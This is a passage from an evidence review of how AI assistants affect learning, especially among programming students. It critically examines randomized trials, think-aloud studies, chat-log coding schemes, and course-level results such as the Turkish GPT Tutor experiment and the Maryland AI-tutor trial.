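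The clear losses appeared on tests closely tied to the work people had just handed over to the assistant, such as recalling their own code or finding the kinds of errors the assistant had prevented. The Munich team tested knowledge and code comprehension more generally and found no loss. This fits the idea that people don't learn what they don't practise. But the German students also showed no loss, even though they had to write code very much like the exercises they had been able to hand over.

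People's expectations about the test may also matter. The German students had already taken one version of it and earned a euro for every correct answer, so they had good reason to make sure they could manage without AI. Contractor and Reyes, whose students learned more with AI, also paid for performance. The Sydney students received a voucher and Shen and Tamkin's developers received a flat fee, regardless of their scores. People who expect to gain from learning may use an assistant more carefully, which would fit Grinschgl and colleagues' finding that offloading harms memory less when people know a test is coming. However, this pattern comes from a handful of very different experiments, and nobody has yet randomly varied the payment in a programming trial.

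According to the theory of desirable difficulties, students could do well with AI at first and fall behind later. Neither of the experiments here with a delayed test found this. The children who used Codex did as well as those without it at first and slightly better after a week, while the Sydney students who used AI were behind those without it by about the same amount on both tests. But a week is a short delay, since an exam may come months after the homework.

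Among the children and the German students, those who knew more at the start benefited more from AI, perhaps because they could follow the code it produced or knew which questions to ask. Yet the developers learning Trio did worse with AI, even though they had more experience than any of the students. General programming experience may be less useful than knowledge of the topic, and most of those developers had only some of that knowledge. Being told to hurry may also have hurt their results.

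**Freedom to copy.** Blocking copy and paste reduced the number of solutions people asked for, but the German students' final scores barely changed. Among the developers, those who retyped the assistant's code did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. The Munich trial offers the best comparison because it randomly assigned students to ChatGPT, which could give complete answers, or Iris, which gave only hints. The students with ChatGPT scored 14 points higher on the exercise, but the two groups learned about the same amount. In a single session, access to full solutions may therefore matter less than whether students work through them. The field study suggests that the harm from copying builds up over weeks of assignments.

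## Experiments in mathematics, reading and essay writing

Experiments with fractions and reading questions have measured whether people give up sooner once their AI assistant is gone, which none of the programming trials did. Other experiments outside programming help explain why students using AI learn less in some studies and more in others. These results don't fully apply to programming, because students can check a program by running it and may have to work on a single bug for an hour.

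### Answers or hints in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

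The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

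| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The AI rows add the estimated effect of each tool to the average for classes without AI.)

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made almost no difference in the exam, with an interval from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. Students with GPT Tutor therefore probably avoided most of the loss, but their far higher practice scores led to little extra learning.

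Students with GPT Base mostly asked it for answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly asked for help or tried the problem themselves.

The two tools also differed in accuracy. GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed students by misleading them. In an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers tested this by checking whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. Its mistakes in method lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. Students were also no better at catching simple arithmetic slips than mistakes in method, though they knew arithmetic well. The researchers conclude that the harm came mostly from copying.

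That is plausible, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish it. For a problem that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the total, and a loss of that size could be due to chance. Coding assistants now seldom get a beginner's exercise wrong, so only the harm from copying is likely to carry over to programming.

Students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they had not. So GPT Tutor also gave students an illusion of understanding, even though they had to do more of the work themselves.

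A programming class that practises in the lab and then takes a closed-book test would look much like these lessons. However, a wrong program often crashes or prints something odd, which gives the student a reason to look again, while a wrong answer copied in mathematics gives no such sign. The Munich programming trial found no such difference between full answers and hints, but it could have missed a loss this small. The Turkish exam also came straight after practice, so it can't show what students remembered weeks later.

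Two later studies also found that improved practice scores were followed by little or no gain afterward. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) tested an AI tutor on mathematical proofs, which resemble programs in that each step depends on earlier ones. Students with access to the tutor scored somewhat higher on homework (a standardized effect of 0.23) but no better on exams.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee who used mathematics software with or without an AI tutor designed to avoid giving direct answers, and tested students a week later. Students with the tutor attempted fewer questions and worked more slowly, but needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. The clearest gain a week later was about 3 percentage points, on the first exercise they had practised. This gain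 was only marginally significant, and appeared among students who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments. Two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the problem and, for the fractions, the solution, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?"

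After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants knew the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not when. The session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

Liu and colleagues measured persistence by how many of the last three problems people skipped. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so someone who was unsure could have guessed. In the reading experiment, an answer given within five seconds also counted as a skip because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

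| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group, others | Effect on solving (*d*) | Skipped: AI group, others | Effect on skipping (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57%, 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71%, 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone in the AI group could meet that threshold by asking the AI for the answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, so more people who struggled with fractions remained in the AI group.

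For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on three easy problems that everyone did before the AI appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the last three problems, in case people were reacting to something disappearing from the screen. The loss in performance shrank to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.26). The reading experiment used similar controls and found clear effects on both measures, but with far fewer people.

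The two measures also overlap, because a skipped fraction problem counted as wrong. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 3 percentage points more problems and solved 6 points fewer. If people would have solved every problem they skipped, skipping accounts for half of the difference. The rest may also have little to do with learning a new skill, since most adults were taught fractions at school. One of the final three problems exactly repeated a practice problem, so the comparison group had already worked on that calculation.

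In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the assistant:

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No assistant available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

These results don't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it scored 12 points higher than those who never had one, although both groups worked without help, so the assistant can't explain that gap. People who were good at fractions or cared more about the task probably chose to ignore it, and weaker or less interested people may have chosen to ask for answers. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems beforehand, but such a short test could easily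 miss differences in ability.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. The second idea is about metacognition, but the experiments tested neither idea.

Programming students rarely have a skip button, but they might give up by leaving a function blank or by reopening the assistant at the first error message. They also have marks to lose, whereas these participants were paid the same whether they tried or not. The experiments make it plausible that AI help makes people less willing to struggle for the next few minutes. None of them followed people for longer than 15 minutes, so they don't show whether a student would abandon a bug sooner after a term of using an assistant.

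### Time spent and learning per minute

In the essay-writing experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States each had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students allowed to use AI and those who were not both spent about 33 minutes on average. The AI group then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI (0.28 SD, *p* = 0.021). On an unexpected second test a week later, they scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD, *p* = 0.068).

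Cheating may account for part of the first gain. Students in the AI group were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result doesn't have this problem, but its 95% confidence interval (about −0.01 to 0.44 SD) just includes zero.

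Equal study time lets the experiment isolate the second factor in this equation:

learning = minutes studied × learning per minute

In this experiment, a session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 SD, and access to AI added 0.28 SD, or about 28%. Suppose for simplicity that learning grows in proportion to time. Students with AI would then lose their whole advantage by studying 22% less, which is about seven minutes here:

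1.28 × 0.78 ≈ 1.00

If they studied a third less, as the students with ChatGPT did in the Sydney programming experiment, they would learn 14% less overall:

1.28 × 0.67 ≈ 0.86

The same tool could therefore help in a laboratory session of fixed length but do harm when students finish homework as fast as they can. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues that fits this explanation. Chinese secondary students who used AI lost marks in exams mainly if they were among the fastest to finish their homework, while AI users who spent as long on it as other students got the same marks as them. Nobody assigned students to work fast or slowly, though, so the fast ones may have lost marks because they cared less.

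Differences in practice time can't explain all the results. The Turkish students practised during a lesson, so those with GPT Base could not leave early, yet they still learned less. Doing more exercises doesn't guarantee learning either. In the Tennessee experiment, requiring three correct answers in a row led students to complete 4.62 more questions in the first exercise, but by itself did not clearly improve their scores a week later.

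How students spend their time probably matters as much. At Middlebury, the AI group spent 5.3 percentage points less of its time on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching. That shift suits a test on carbon capture, but it could hurt a beginner in programming, who needs practice writing code. Such a student might do better on questions about what a loop is and worse when asked to write one.

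A week later, the AI group wrote essays without AI that were, if anything, slightly better (0.24 SD, *p* = 0.083), so these students did not seem to lose writing skill. But they had been writing essays for years, whereas a beginner who has AI write their code has not yet learned to write it themselves.

Contractor and Reyes also classified how students had used ChatGPT, based on the conversation logs. Of the AI users, 61% worked with it, mostly to get explanations, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. A week later, those who had worked with it scored 0.24 SD above the comparison group, and those who had it do the work scored 0.24 SD below.

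The second figure is very weak evidence. About 70% of the 107 students in the AI group used AI, so 9% of the users is only six or seven people, and chance could easily explain their lower score (*p* = 0.538). The classification is also unstable. In a version from July 2026, Contractor and Reyes put 32% of users in the group that had AI do the work, compared with 9% in October. Students also chose how to use the tool, so those who delegated may have been less interested from the start.

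Experiments that randomly steer students towards one use of a tool provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish one. In four of them, steering students towards learning raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The Munich trial was one exception. In the other, written advice led students to paste questions less often but did not raise their exam scores.

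The Middlebury results don't fit the illusion of understanding. Students who had AI rated their knowledge no higher than students without AI rated theirs, although they had learned more. They also guessed that AI had raised their scores on the later test by 3.0 percentage points, close to the actual 3.9. Students without AI overestimated its effect, guessing that it would have added 25.5 points.

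Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments that tested people without AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those experiments used specially designed AI tutors. Two recent studies compared such tutors with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked an AI's messages before sending them to pupils in British schools. These pupils did better on the next mathematics topics than pupils tutored directly by humans.

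An average gain of 0.19 SD lies within the confidence interval that Maier and colleagues found for programming exams without AI, so programming may not be an exception. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, also found no significant differences between disciplines. Still, a tutor that explains fractions differs from an assistant that writes the whole program, so we can learn little about either from an average over both.

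### ChatGPT and training in critical thinking

If students stop thinking when they use AI, teaching them to think might help. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) tested training in causal reasoning on 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. Students had ChatGPT, the training, both or neither.

The training was a short game that used examples and feedback to teach students to explain why one thing leads to another and to state when their explanation would fail. The students without training played a version that didn't teach reasoning. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how to get former students to notice and buy the university's merchandise, and master's students graded the advice from 1 to 5.

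ChatGPT raised the grade by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 without AI or training. The training did not raise grades, but it changed what students wrote. Among students without ChatGPT, trained students explained mechanisms more (by about 0.55 SD), said more about when their ideas might fail (about 0.85 SD) and proposed more varied ideas. Trained students with ChatGPT also wrote this way. ChatGPT alone did not have this effect, so the trained students must at least have asked it for such reasoning or added it themselves.

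OpenAI sells ChatGPT to universities, so it has an interest in these results. Two of the researchers work there, a third did during the project, and a fourth was a paid contractor. Bocconi is also a customer or partner of some kind, since MediaLaws' *Training the Mind in the Age of Machines* reports that the university's community has had free access to ChatGPT Plus since June 2025. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to compare the company's account with what the researchers measured.

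OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT" and had to evaluate its responses. The experiment can't support that claim, because Asirvatham and colleagues did not trace how students arrived at their answers. A student could have pasted in the task and submitted the reply.

Students who had ChatGPT did not complete any task without it afterwards. Their final survey asked about attitudes and how they had used the tool. The 0.86-point gain therefore reflects performance with ChatGPT's help, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say whether students acquired any knowledge. Only students who had the training without ChatGPT showed unassisted gains in reasoning. Those gains were measured minutes after the game and, in the main task, after a reminder to use what they had learned.

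The researchers also assigned whole classes to each condition. There were only 13 classes, three or four per condition, so one unusual class could noticeably shift the smaller effects, though probably not the large gain from ChatGPT.

The training is more interesting for programming than the grades are. Asking when a marketing idea would fail is much like asking which input would break a program. The graders gave no credit for that kind of thinking and may have penalized it, but a programming teacher can reward it by testing the code on an empty list. A short lesson might get beginners to ask the question while using an assistant. To find out whether they then become better programmers, researchers would need to have them write and test a program without the assistant.

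## What learners do while the assistant is open

A test taken without AI can show that students learned less, but not whether they planned or checked less while working. To find that out, researchers have to watch students work by asking them to think aloud, tracking their eye movements, recording their screens or collecting their conversations with the assistant. Each method misses something, and the same student can look careful in one record and careless in another.

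### Watching 21 beginners

In a think-aloud session, students say what they are thinking as they work. This is the closest researchers can get to hearing someone plan, but students may fall silent just when the problem gets hard. An eye tracker records where on the screen a student looks and for how long. It can show that a student never looked at an explanation, but not whether someone who looked at it understood it. A screen recording shows every edit, paste and pause, but not the reasons for them.

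Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, combined all three. They watched 21 students from an introductory C++ course write a program that reads whole numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. Students had 35 minutes and could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot's autocomplete, which their course had used from the start. Two researchers labelled each line of the session notes with a stage of problem solving and any metacognitive difficulty, such as misreading the task or refusing to give up a failing approach. Their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

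Ten students had at least one of these difficulties and 11 had none. Those with difficulties took 23 minutes on average and the others took 12, though 20 of the 21 finished.

Students who didn't struggle usually knew what they wanted before Copilot offered it. The fastest student named three variables, checked Copilot's suggested loop against the task description, accepted it and finished in five minutes. The share of suggestions a student accepts is a poor guide to how much they are thinking. Students who struggled accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, compared with about a quarter for the rest, but four of the ten who struggled accepted 22% or less, while the fastest student accepted 33%.

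Several students were trying to plan when Copilot's suggestions broke their concentration, which doesn't look like laziness. One said that it "overloaded my brain" because new suggestions made them lose their train of thought. Another misread the task and began counting odd and even numbers. Copilot filled in long blocks of this wrong program and ChatGPT helped fix its details, so it soon looked nearly finished. The student reread the task several times before noticing the mistake. In an earlier study without AI, beginners had misread the same exercise, but they had to write the wrong program themselves.

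The recordings also contradicted what students said about themselves. One described using ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver" and asked it for instructions but not the full answer. ChatGPT supplied both, and the student started on the instructions, then scrolled down to the code and copied it. The student later asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" In a chat log, that first request would look like careful help-seeking. Another student looked straight past ChatGPT's explanation to its code. One of the faster students also misreported what they had done, claiming not to have used Copilot after typing out some of its suggestions character by character.

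Prather and colleagues conclude that AI may widen the gap between stronger and weaker students and leave the weaker ones with an illusion of competence. In the earlier study, 11 of 31 students ran out of time and knew they had failed, but in this one, nine of the ten who struggled finished with a working program. The conclusion is plausible, but this study had no comparison group without AI and no test of learning, and the researchers inferred the illusion from what students said and did. Some remarks suggest that students were aware of how little they understood, such as when one of the ten admitted afterwards, "I really don't understand code at all".

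Other studies also found that many beginners do little to check the assistant's output. *Student-AI Interaction* (2024) followed 15 students in a first programming course and found that in about a third of cases they gave ChatGPT the full task without trying it first. Few verified the solutions. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites an eye-tracking study in which students with little confidence in their own ability were more easily misled by wrong AI output.

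### Sorting thousands of requests

Laboratory sessions take a long time to analyse, and students know someone is watching. Chat logs can cover a whole course, but researchers need a set of rules, called a coding scheme, for sorting each request.

*Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted requests from a beginners' programming course in Japan into planning, monitoring and evaluating. A later study of the same course by Ma and colleagues used almost the same ten detailed codes but grouped them by the kind of help requested. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) ranked requests in six tiers by how much of the problem the student had already worked out. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rated both how students asked for help and how they used the reply.

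Suppose two students are working on the passing-grades exercise. One writes, "Write a Python program that averages the passing grades in a list." The other pastes in her program and writes, "It prints 53.3 for 60, 70 and 90, but I expected 80. Am I dividing by all three grades instead of the two passes?" The schemes would sort these invented requests as follows:

| Scheme | "Write a Python program..." | "Am I dividing by all three...?" |
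|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2025) | Planning | Monitoring |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | Implementation help | Debugging help |
| Jin and colleagues (request only) | Passive | Constructive, since she proposes a cause |
| Shakiba and Chaffey | Delegating the problem | Analysing an existing system |

The last two schemes separate delegating from checking. The first scheme counts a request for the whole program as planning because it comes when a student would normally plan. This category shows when students ask for help, but not whether they or the assistant did the planning. "Monitoring" is ambiguous in the same way, since it includes both students who have found a fault and students who paste in broken code and ask for a repair.

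| Study | What the researchers coded | Agreement | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2025) | 2,782 of 10,632 logged interactions, from a course with 248 students | 88–100% (kappa 0.79–1.0) | Monitoring most common, evaluating rarest |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | 1,290 requests from 71 students | 92.7% (kappa 0.88) | Debugging 67.0%, implementation 16.8%, concepts 14.6%, reflection 1.6% |
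| Jin and colleagues | 427 stretches of work by 79 students | 83.6% for requests, 71.6% for use of replies | Passive in both: 44.0% |
| Shakiba and Chaffey | 962 requests from 105 students | 87.4% (kappa 0.82) | Looking up facts 25.1%, exploring designs 23.6%, requesting a component 17.9%, delegating 15.8%, analysing an existing system 12.4%, specifying constraints 5.3% |

In the Japanese course, students mostly used the assistant after something had gone wrong. In the later study, students asked it to write code from a description in only 8.5% of requests, though they asked it to correct broken code in another 21.4%. Hardly anyone asked why working code worked or how to improve it.

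The delegation figures from the other two studies, 44% and 15.8%, are hard to compare, so the difference doesn't show that one class was lazier. Jin and colleagues gave students 20 minutes and written instructions for each step, which were easy to paste into the chat. They also rated a request such as "Give me code for adding an element" as passive, while Shakiba and Chaffey would give the student some credit for identifying that component.

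Kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Shakiba and Chaffey agreed on 87.4% of the 261 requests they both coded (0.82 when corrected for chance agreement). They agreed on every case of pure delegation, but in 29 requests one coded the student as exploring designs and the other as specifying constraints. If "specifying constraints" was right for all 29, its share of requests would be about 16%, three times the published figure, so their finding that students rarely specified constraints is shaky.

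High agreement between coders also can't show that a category measures thinking. Two coders could agree every time that "Write a Python program..." counts as planning, even if the student had planned nothing.

### What students do with the reply

Jin and colleagues recorded students' pastes and edits as well as their chats while they built a to-do list in Vue.js, a framework for web pages, which showed what students did after the assistant answered. They classed pasting or retyping the reply as passive, customising it as active, and experimenting with it or writing one's own code from an explanation as constructive. When a stretch of work showed more than one of these, they recorded the most engaged.

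In 46% of the stretches, students' requests and their use of the replies had different ratings. One student kept pasting in the instructions, which would look like delegation to researchers with only the chat log, but then used the replies to write the code independently.

How students use replies also matters because assistants often give them more than they asked for. In the 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, which covered older models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, students who asked whether their code was correct received complete solution code 66.5% of the time. A student who only wanted a check then has to choose whether to study the solution, copy it or ignore it.

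The assistant can also cause behaviour that looks like poor self-regulation. Ma and colleagues describe a student who sent seven messages about a one-line program that had to print its input inside quotation marks. Six submissions failed before one passed. They interpret this as repeated small repairs with no attempt to understand the rule. But the assistant's second reply left out the required quotation marks. The assistant gave code that would print them only after the student described the desired output, so the student may have understood the task better than it did.

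Across the course, sessions with at least three debugging requests in a row averaged 11.9 code submissions, compared with 4.8 for sessions with a single request. Average scores were almost identical because students could resubmit until they passed. The extra submissions might mean that repeated requests are an inefficient way to debug, but a badly stuck student will both ask and submit more often.

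Jin and colleagues tested students afterwards. Those who more often asked a specific question and then copied the reply scored lower, while those who more often asked passively and then wrote their own code scored higher. This fits the idea that practice matters more than how students phrase their questions. The evidence is weak, though, because the average score was 9 out of 10 and the analysis compared nine combinations among about 70 students.

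### What the logs leave out

Students in these courses usually didn't message the assistant. In the later Japanese study, 71 students had 57 exercises each, which makes about 4,000 combinations of student and exercise, but the researchers found only 635 conversations about particular exercises. The log therefore covers at most 16% of the combinations. In the rest, the student may have planned carefully alone, asked a classmate or used a different chatbot.

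Records of AI use can miss students' reliance on AI as well as the work they do without it. Jin and colleagues dropped 11 logs because students had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably another chatbot. Students in Shakiba and Chaffey's course chose which conversations to submit in a weekly journal, and 40 of the 145 reported no AI use. The journals carried no marks, and the lecturers promised not to use them to reduce grades, but students may still have left out the conversations that made them look worst.

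A request for code can also follow careful planning on paper, which the log doesn't record. Shakiba and Chaffey make such earlier thinking harder to detect by classifying each message without looking at the ones before it. If the student who suspected that the divisor was wrong next wrote "fix it", they would count that message as delegation, even though she had already diagnosed the fault.

Vague requests may also reflect a lack of knowledge. In Jin and colleagues' survey, 17 of 91 students said they found it hard to decide what to ask or how to ask it. A student who can't tell whether the problem is in a loop or a function may have little choice but to paste in everything.

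Chat logs miss any evaluating that students do outside the chat, whereas Fan and colleagues' process maps missed what they did inside it. Researchers could estimate how often the codes mislead by recording some students thinking aloud and comparing what they said with the codes for their messages. None of the four log studies did this.

### A habit or a response to circumstances

If metacognitive laziness is a lasting habit, the same students should delegate more than others across tasks and weeks. If it is a response to circumstances, a student who delegates one week might plan carefully the next.

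Shakiba and Chaffey looked for such changes in 27 first-year students at the University of Sydney who submitted journals in at least five of the ten weeks. In their software engineering course, the students built an app with tools that need little conventional programming. The median student made requests in five of the six tiers. Twenty-one of the 27 delegated a whole problem at least once, but delegation was the most frequent kind of request for only six.

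In the full class, exploring designs made up 48% of requests while students were deciding what their app should do, but only 9.5% once they were building and testing it. By then, they more often asked the assistant to examine an error or a piece of their own work. Lectures and advice on using AI also changed over those weeks, so the stage of the project may not fully explain the shift.

The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in tiers lay between students:

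share between students = variance between students / (variance between students + variance within students)

Differences between students accounted for 32% of the variation in their contribution. The other 68% was variation among one student's requests within the same phase of the work, because the calculation had already adjusted for phase. The split therefore doesn't support Shakiba and Chaffey's conclusion that students' contribution depended more on the phase than on who they were.

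Nor does a large share within students rule out habits. Imagine that half of a class always delegates 20% of its requests and the other half 60%. These are stable habits, and one group delegates three times as often as the other. Counting each delegated request as 1 and every other request as 0, the variance between students is 0.04 and the average variance within them is 0.20:

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20) ≈ 17%

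Differences between students account for only a sixth of the variation, because even students who delegate heavily do something else 40% of the time. Shakiba and Chaffey, using a different scale, found almost twice that share. Their result is therefore consistent with real differences in habit, but it is evidence against the idea that some students always delegate.

Deadlines may lead students to delegate considerably more, but this study can't confirm that they have any effect. Students delegated in 19.8% of requests in weeks with a deadline or quiz and 13.3% in other weeks, but a few students who sent many requests in deadline weeks could account for much of that gap. After the researchers allowed for repeated requests from the same student, the odds of delegating were 28% higher in deadline weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% lower to 75% higher. Of the 27 students, 12 delegated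 a larger share of their requests in those weeks, eight a smaller share and seven the same share.

In interviews for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), which wasn't specific to programming, two students linked deadline pressure to thinking less independently or relying more on AI. Another said they learned by asking AI questions step by step but had also become lazier.

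Students' behaviour looks steadier within a single session. Jin and colleagues found that after students had asked passively and used the reply passively, they were more likely than chance to do the same in the next stretch of work. Yet students' ratings of their own motivation, confidence and metacognition did not predict how they asked for help or used the replies. They also relied on the assistant in much the same way for ideas they already knew as for ones they didn't, which counts against the idea that they were sensibly delegating what they had mastered and practising the rest. This pattern could be a habit, or students may have just settled into a routine for 20 minutes.

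The same doubt applies to the six patterns of use in the trial with Trio, since each developer took part in only one session. Comparing two sessions doesn't resolve this doubt if the tasks differ. *Analysis of Types of Inquiries in Student-AI Interaction* (2026) logged students' questions in two C++ labs and notes that the questions may have changed because the material was harder as well as because habits changed. A stronger study would give the same students equally difficult exercises over several months and randomly vary the deadlines. If the same students delegated most under both long and short deadlines, that would be good evidence of a habit.

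## Evidence from whole courses and from surveys

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two. A course lasts months, long enough for habits to form and small losses to add up. But courses are harder to study, because teachers differ and students can use whatever AI they like at home.

### A semester with an AI tutor at Maryland

The study with the strongest design is a randomized trial at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which would get an AI tutor for their classes. Fifteen instructors got the tutor and 15 did not, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*.

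The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials that the instructor had selected. Students found it on the website where they already read course pages and handed in work, but nobody had to use it. In comparisons between classes taking the same course, access to the tutor had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of access (SD) |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Course pages viewed | −0.37 |
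| Days active on the course website | −0.51 |
| Participation (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) | −0.90 |

When the researchers also included instructors whose courses were merely similar, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD, reported as *p* < 0.10. That usually means *p* was above 0.05, in which case the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.6 SD to roughly zero. The abstract of an October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure for grades. Estimated losses were more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to go to college.

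The number of students makes the trial look more precise than it is. Everyone in a class shares the same teaching and usually the same marking, so one strict marker can lower dozens of grades at once. Suppose that 10% of the variation in grades lies between instructors. With about 79 students per instructor, the trial would be about as informative as one that randomized this many students individually:

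2,379 / (1 + 78 × 0.1) ≈ 270

Matching instructors by course wins back some of that precision. But the same-course comparisons, which gave the larger loss, also involved fewer instructors.

A bigger puzzle is that hardly anyone used the tutor. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, puts the share of students with access who chose to use it at about 15%. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, adds that about 40% of those users had only one session, and that most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses. If the tutor affected only the people who used it, and 15% of students did so in the same-course comparisons too, the average loss among users would have to be:

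0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A loss that large would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. The same calculation for participation gives 6 standard deviations, which is absurd. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that with so little use we should expect effects close to zero, and that the large negative estimates aren't credible on their face.

The blogger L O L G O P (2026) reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that grades fell even among students who never opened the tutor, and suggests that having it on the course website made AI seem expected or permitted. Students might then have done more of their work with ChatGPT. But the instructors who got the tutor might also have happened to mark more strictly or set fewer online quizzes. That would lower grades and participation even if AI had no effect, and it is hard to rule out with so few instructors.

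Even among users, the trial barely tested tutoring. The tool gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to its guiding mode at the end of term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The 74% includes both students who asked what a term means and students who wanted the answer to question 4, so it doesn't show how much thinking students handed over to the tool. Liu, Sweet and colleagues make the same point.

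The estimates pool courses from the sciences, social sciences, humanities and education, so they would reveal little about programming even if some of the classes taught it. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who requested and co-authored the study, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study", and the university has not yet offered the tutor to all its students. The trial gives no sign that adding a tutor to a course website raises grades, and it is poor evidence that using one lowers them.

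Having the same instructor teach both groups removes one of these problems. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor compared two sections of a course over a semester and banned AI in the morning one. Students in the section with AI did no better on supervised exams or in their final grades, but they were more confident and scored higher on in-class activities. In Maryland, by contrast, participation fell. With only two sections, though, any of these results could be due to the kind of student who signs up for a morning class.

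### Programming students who turn to AI first

Neither study was about programming. At the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), researchers followed 160 first-year students in three programming courses in spring 2026. The students could use AI for coding, explanations and debugging during the semester, but not in the exam (Forskning.no, *Studenter som ikke brukte KI, presterte best på eksamen*, 2026). The exam therefore tested what they could do without AI after a whole course, which none of the laboratory trials could do.

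Students who had not used AI did best. Vegard Johansen, a professor on the project, says that those who automatically turned to AI when they met a problem got clearly lower grades. NTNU produced and paid for the article. Writing for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Toftaker and Egge (2026) went a little further in *Begynte å bruke KI i 2022*. They wrote that students who make themselves dependent on AI drop down the grade scale, which sounds as if AI caused the drop.

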